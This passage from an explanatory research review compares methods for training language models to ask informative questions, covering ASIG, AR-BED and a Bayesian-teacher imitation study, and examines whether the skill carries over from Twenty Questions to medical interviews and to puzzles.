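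*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) describes ASIG, an earlier training method with a similar problem. ASIG rewards a model's questions for their expected information gain, but the model being trained supplies both the candidate answers and the probabilities. If the model wrongly assigns a high probability to otters eating only plants, ASIG will misestimate how informative the question about meat is. The standard for a good question also shifts as training changes the model's probabilities.

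In the comparison by Kriz and colleagues, ASIG did no better than the untrained model when neither could reason. With reasoning, ASIG improved a lot but still did worse than AR-BED on everything except celebrities, where the two were about equal. Each training step also took 2.9 times as long. However, Kriz and colleagues left out the half of ASIG's reward that gives the model 5 points for naming the target and takes away 1 for each question that doesn't name it.

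With the full reward, Hartmann and colleagues more than doubled the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B on animals and plants, neither of which was used in the training. The 14B model gained only 4.2 and 1.8 points. ASIG did better than BED-LLM in two of four comparisons and was at least 25 times faster. But the 7B model also learned to guess specific answers earlier in the game. Hartmann and colleagues have not separated the effects of the two rewards, so the 7B model's improvement may come more from the reward for correct guesses than from better questions.

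### Training on mammals only

In an AR-BED experiment, Kriz and colleagues trained one model on a list of 100 varied animals and another on a list of 100 mammals. They told both models that the target could be any animal. With the second list, the answer to "Is it a mammal?" is always "yes", so the question earns no reward, though it is one of the best to ask about animals in general.

The model trained on mammals solved 16.7 per cent of games with animal targets and gained 0.35 bits per question, compared with 41.3 per cent and 0.48 bits for the model trained on varied animals. On targets that were not mammals, it did worse than the untrained model. The model trained on varied animals also did better than it on mammals, plants, celebrities and countries. Kriz and colleagues suggest that varied animals expose the model to more features to ask about. They changed both the training targets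 and the list, so the experiment does not show which change made the model worse.

The same fault hid the shared storage in the directory example, but here the training also teaches the model not to ask the question that would expose it. Someone who finds the fault in a scaffold can add the missing hypotheses to the list, but a trained model needs retraining. Starting with a longer list may help. Going from 100 to 200 varied animals raised the solve rate on plants from 28.0 to 40.7 per cent, but made little difference on animals.

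### Questions that pay off later

A model rewarded for immediate information also gets no credit for preparatory steps, like logging in to the archive server. Kriz and colleagues tested this with an artificial diagnosis problem that has 32 diseases and 25 tests. One test reveals nothing about the disease but shows which eight of the other 24 tests will be informative for the patient.

The researchers trained two versions of a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The first earned a reward only for the information from its next test, and learned to start with a test that revealed something about the disease. The second also earned a reward for the information from the test after that, and learned to start with the preparatory test. After one test, the second version identified the disease in only 3.1 per cent of cases, no better than a random guess. After five tests, it identified it in 75.0 per cent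 of cases, compared with 30.2 per cent for the first version.

The researchers designed this problem so that planning ahead would help. In Twenty Questions, where almost any sensible question reveals something immediately, looking further ahead added less than 0.02 bits per question.

### From Twenty Questions to patients

The strongest claim by Kriz and colleagues is that training on Twenty Questions transfers to MediQ, a benchmark in which a model interviews a simulated patient. For this test, they trained a new model on a medical version of Twenty Questions rather than using the one trained on animals. The hidden target was one of 50 diseases in dermatology, neurology or gastroenterology, which they took from MediQ's answer options.

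On MediQ, the model asked five questions and GPT-5 answered as the patient. A separate copy of GPT-5 then read the interview and chose one of four diagnoses. The dermatology cases below exclude any whose correct diagnosis was on the dermatology training list. The other cases come from specialties not used in training, such as psychiatry and cardiology.

| Cases | Correct after the untrained model's questions | Correct after AR-BED's questions |
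|---|---|---|
| Dermatology, 95 cases | 86 (90.5%, standard error 3.0) | 90 (94.7%, standard error 2.3) |
| Other specialties, 92 cases | 78 (84.8%, standard error 3.8) | 83 (90.2%, standard error 3.1) |

AR-BED led to four more correct diagnoses in dermatology and five more elsewhere. Both models interviewed the same patients, so the fairest comparison counts the cases in which only one of them led to the right diagnosis. At best, AR-BED gained four dermatology cases and lost none, which could easily be chance, since four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. The two groups combined would give stronger evidence if AR-BED lost few cases. The average probability that GPT-5 gave to the correct diagnosis also rose, from 76.0 to 79.2 per cent in dermatology and from 72.8 to 78.1 per cent elsewhere, so the improvement may well be real.

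If so, the transfer is moderate. In the interview, unlike in the game, the questions are open-ended and the model can see the four possible diagnoses. But training on diseases may also have taught the model which symptoms distinguish them, which is medical knowledge rather than a general skill at asking questions.

Hartmann and colleagues come closer to testing the general skill, because they trained their models on ordinary Twenty Questions and then ran them on MediQ. Accuracy rose from 46.7 to 47.6 per cent for the 7B model and from 54.1 to 54.2 per cent for the 14B model. After training, the 7B model committed to wrong answers slightly less often, and the 14B model slightly more often. The 7B model's gain of 0.9 points is very little, though Hartmann and colleagues describe it as transferring well. The models also had to make the diagnosis themselves, so they may have asked better questions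 without diagnosing more accurately. Having GPT-5 make the diagnoses from the same interviews would show whether this happened. So would testing the AR-BED model, which was trained on animals, on MediQ.

### Copying a Bayesian agent

*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (November 2026) tests transfer between tasks that have much less in common. The researchers wrote a program, the "teacher", that tracks probabilities for everything hidden in a puzzle and always asks the question with the highest expected information gain. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to copy the teacher's questions on thousands of made-up puzzles. In a second version, the model also learned to write a summary of the teacher's probabilities before acting.

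In the first of three tasks, the model works out three hidden logic circuits by asking for up to 18 of their 24 outputs. In the second, it asks a simulated user to compare ten pairs of films and then recommends one of 40 other films. In the third, it finds a secret word in a list of 40 and learns after each guess which letters were right.

| Measure | Untrained | Copies questions only | Copies questions and beliefs | Teacher |
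|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three circuits correct, % | 0 | 92.0 | 92.7 | 100 |
| Recommends the user's favourite film, % | 3.2 | 8.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 |
| Average attempts to find the word | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

The training worked very well within each task. Writing down beliefs made little difference for circuits, where the answers to the questions are most of the solution, but it made a large difference where the model had to draw inferences from the answers. In about 80 per cent of word games, the untrained model's first three guesses gave it enough information to identify the word, but it usually failed to do so.

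The researchers then trained models on two of the tasks and tested them on the third. They put all three into a common format, so that an unfamiliar layout would not cause failures. The reformatting slightly changed the untrained model's scores.

| Measure on the left-out task | Untrained | Trained on the other two tasks | Trained on this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three circuits correct, % | 0 | 0 | 92.0 |
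| Questions reveal enough to identify the circuits, % | 45.7 | 4.7 | 99.7 |
| Recommends the user's favourite film, % | 2.2 | 2.8 | 34.5 |
| Average attempts to find the word | 30.6 | 30.0 | 3.4 |

None of the three success measures improved by more than chance could explain. On circuits, training made the model's questions much worse, partly because the model repeated itself on 39 per cent of its turns. The model still did well on the two tasks it had practised, so the training had some effect there.

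A second experiment tested the principle more directly by training models to rank eight possible questions by how much information each would bring. Each model was tested on a task left out of its training, where it had to beat both the untrained model and a model trained on shuffled scores. The researchers had decided in advance to count the principle as transferring if the trained models did this on at least two of the three tasks, but they did it on none. On circuits, the trained model chose worse than random. It seemed to have picked up a preference for inputs with many 1s, which does not help on that task.

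### Why the results differ

The researchers conclude that their models learned a separate procedure for each task instead of a general sense of which questions are informative. They leave open whether more varied training or a common way of writing down beliefs would change this.

Differences in how similar the tasks are probably explain much of the contrast with AR-BED. Someone who has learned to split animals by diet or habitat can split plants by size or climate in the same way, and a language model has already learned the relevant facts. Requesting an output from a logic circuit and comparing two films have little in common except the principle of expected information gain. The study contrasts its results with earlier work in which models that learned to copy a Bayesian program's predictions also applied the skill to new recommendation and shopping tasks. Those tasks were also more similar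 to each other, and the models did not have to choose questions.

The form of training may also matter. AR-BED rewards any informative question in the model's own words and reinforces the reasoning behind it. The models that copied the teacher learned particular moves and a different notation for each task. Copying does not always prevent transfer, since the agents that Lampinen and colleagues trained also copied an expert and handled new causal links. But every test in that study had the same layout and required the same routine.

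The AR-BED models also had help on MediQ, where GPT-5 made the diagnosis. The copying models had to solve the left-out puzzle themselves. That could explain why they failed to name the right word or film, but not why they asked circuit questions that were uninformative no matter who interpreted the answers.

The number of training tasks is another possible cause. Two tasks may be too few for the model to separate the common principle from the details of each. Tajwar and colleagues trained the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, on nine kinds of game and found that what it learned transferred to a tenth, so the model is evidently capable of some transfer. Researchers could test this explanation by training the model on those nine games with AR-BED's reward and then testing it on the circuits. They could repeat the training with two games instead of nine, and with copying instead of a reward, to see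 which difference matters.

Even then, the training would not teach a model to notice when it needs to investigate. Singh and colleagues came closer to teaching this by training on altered environments.
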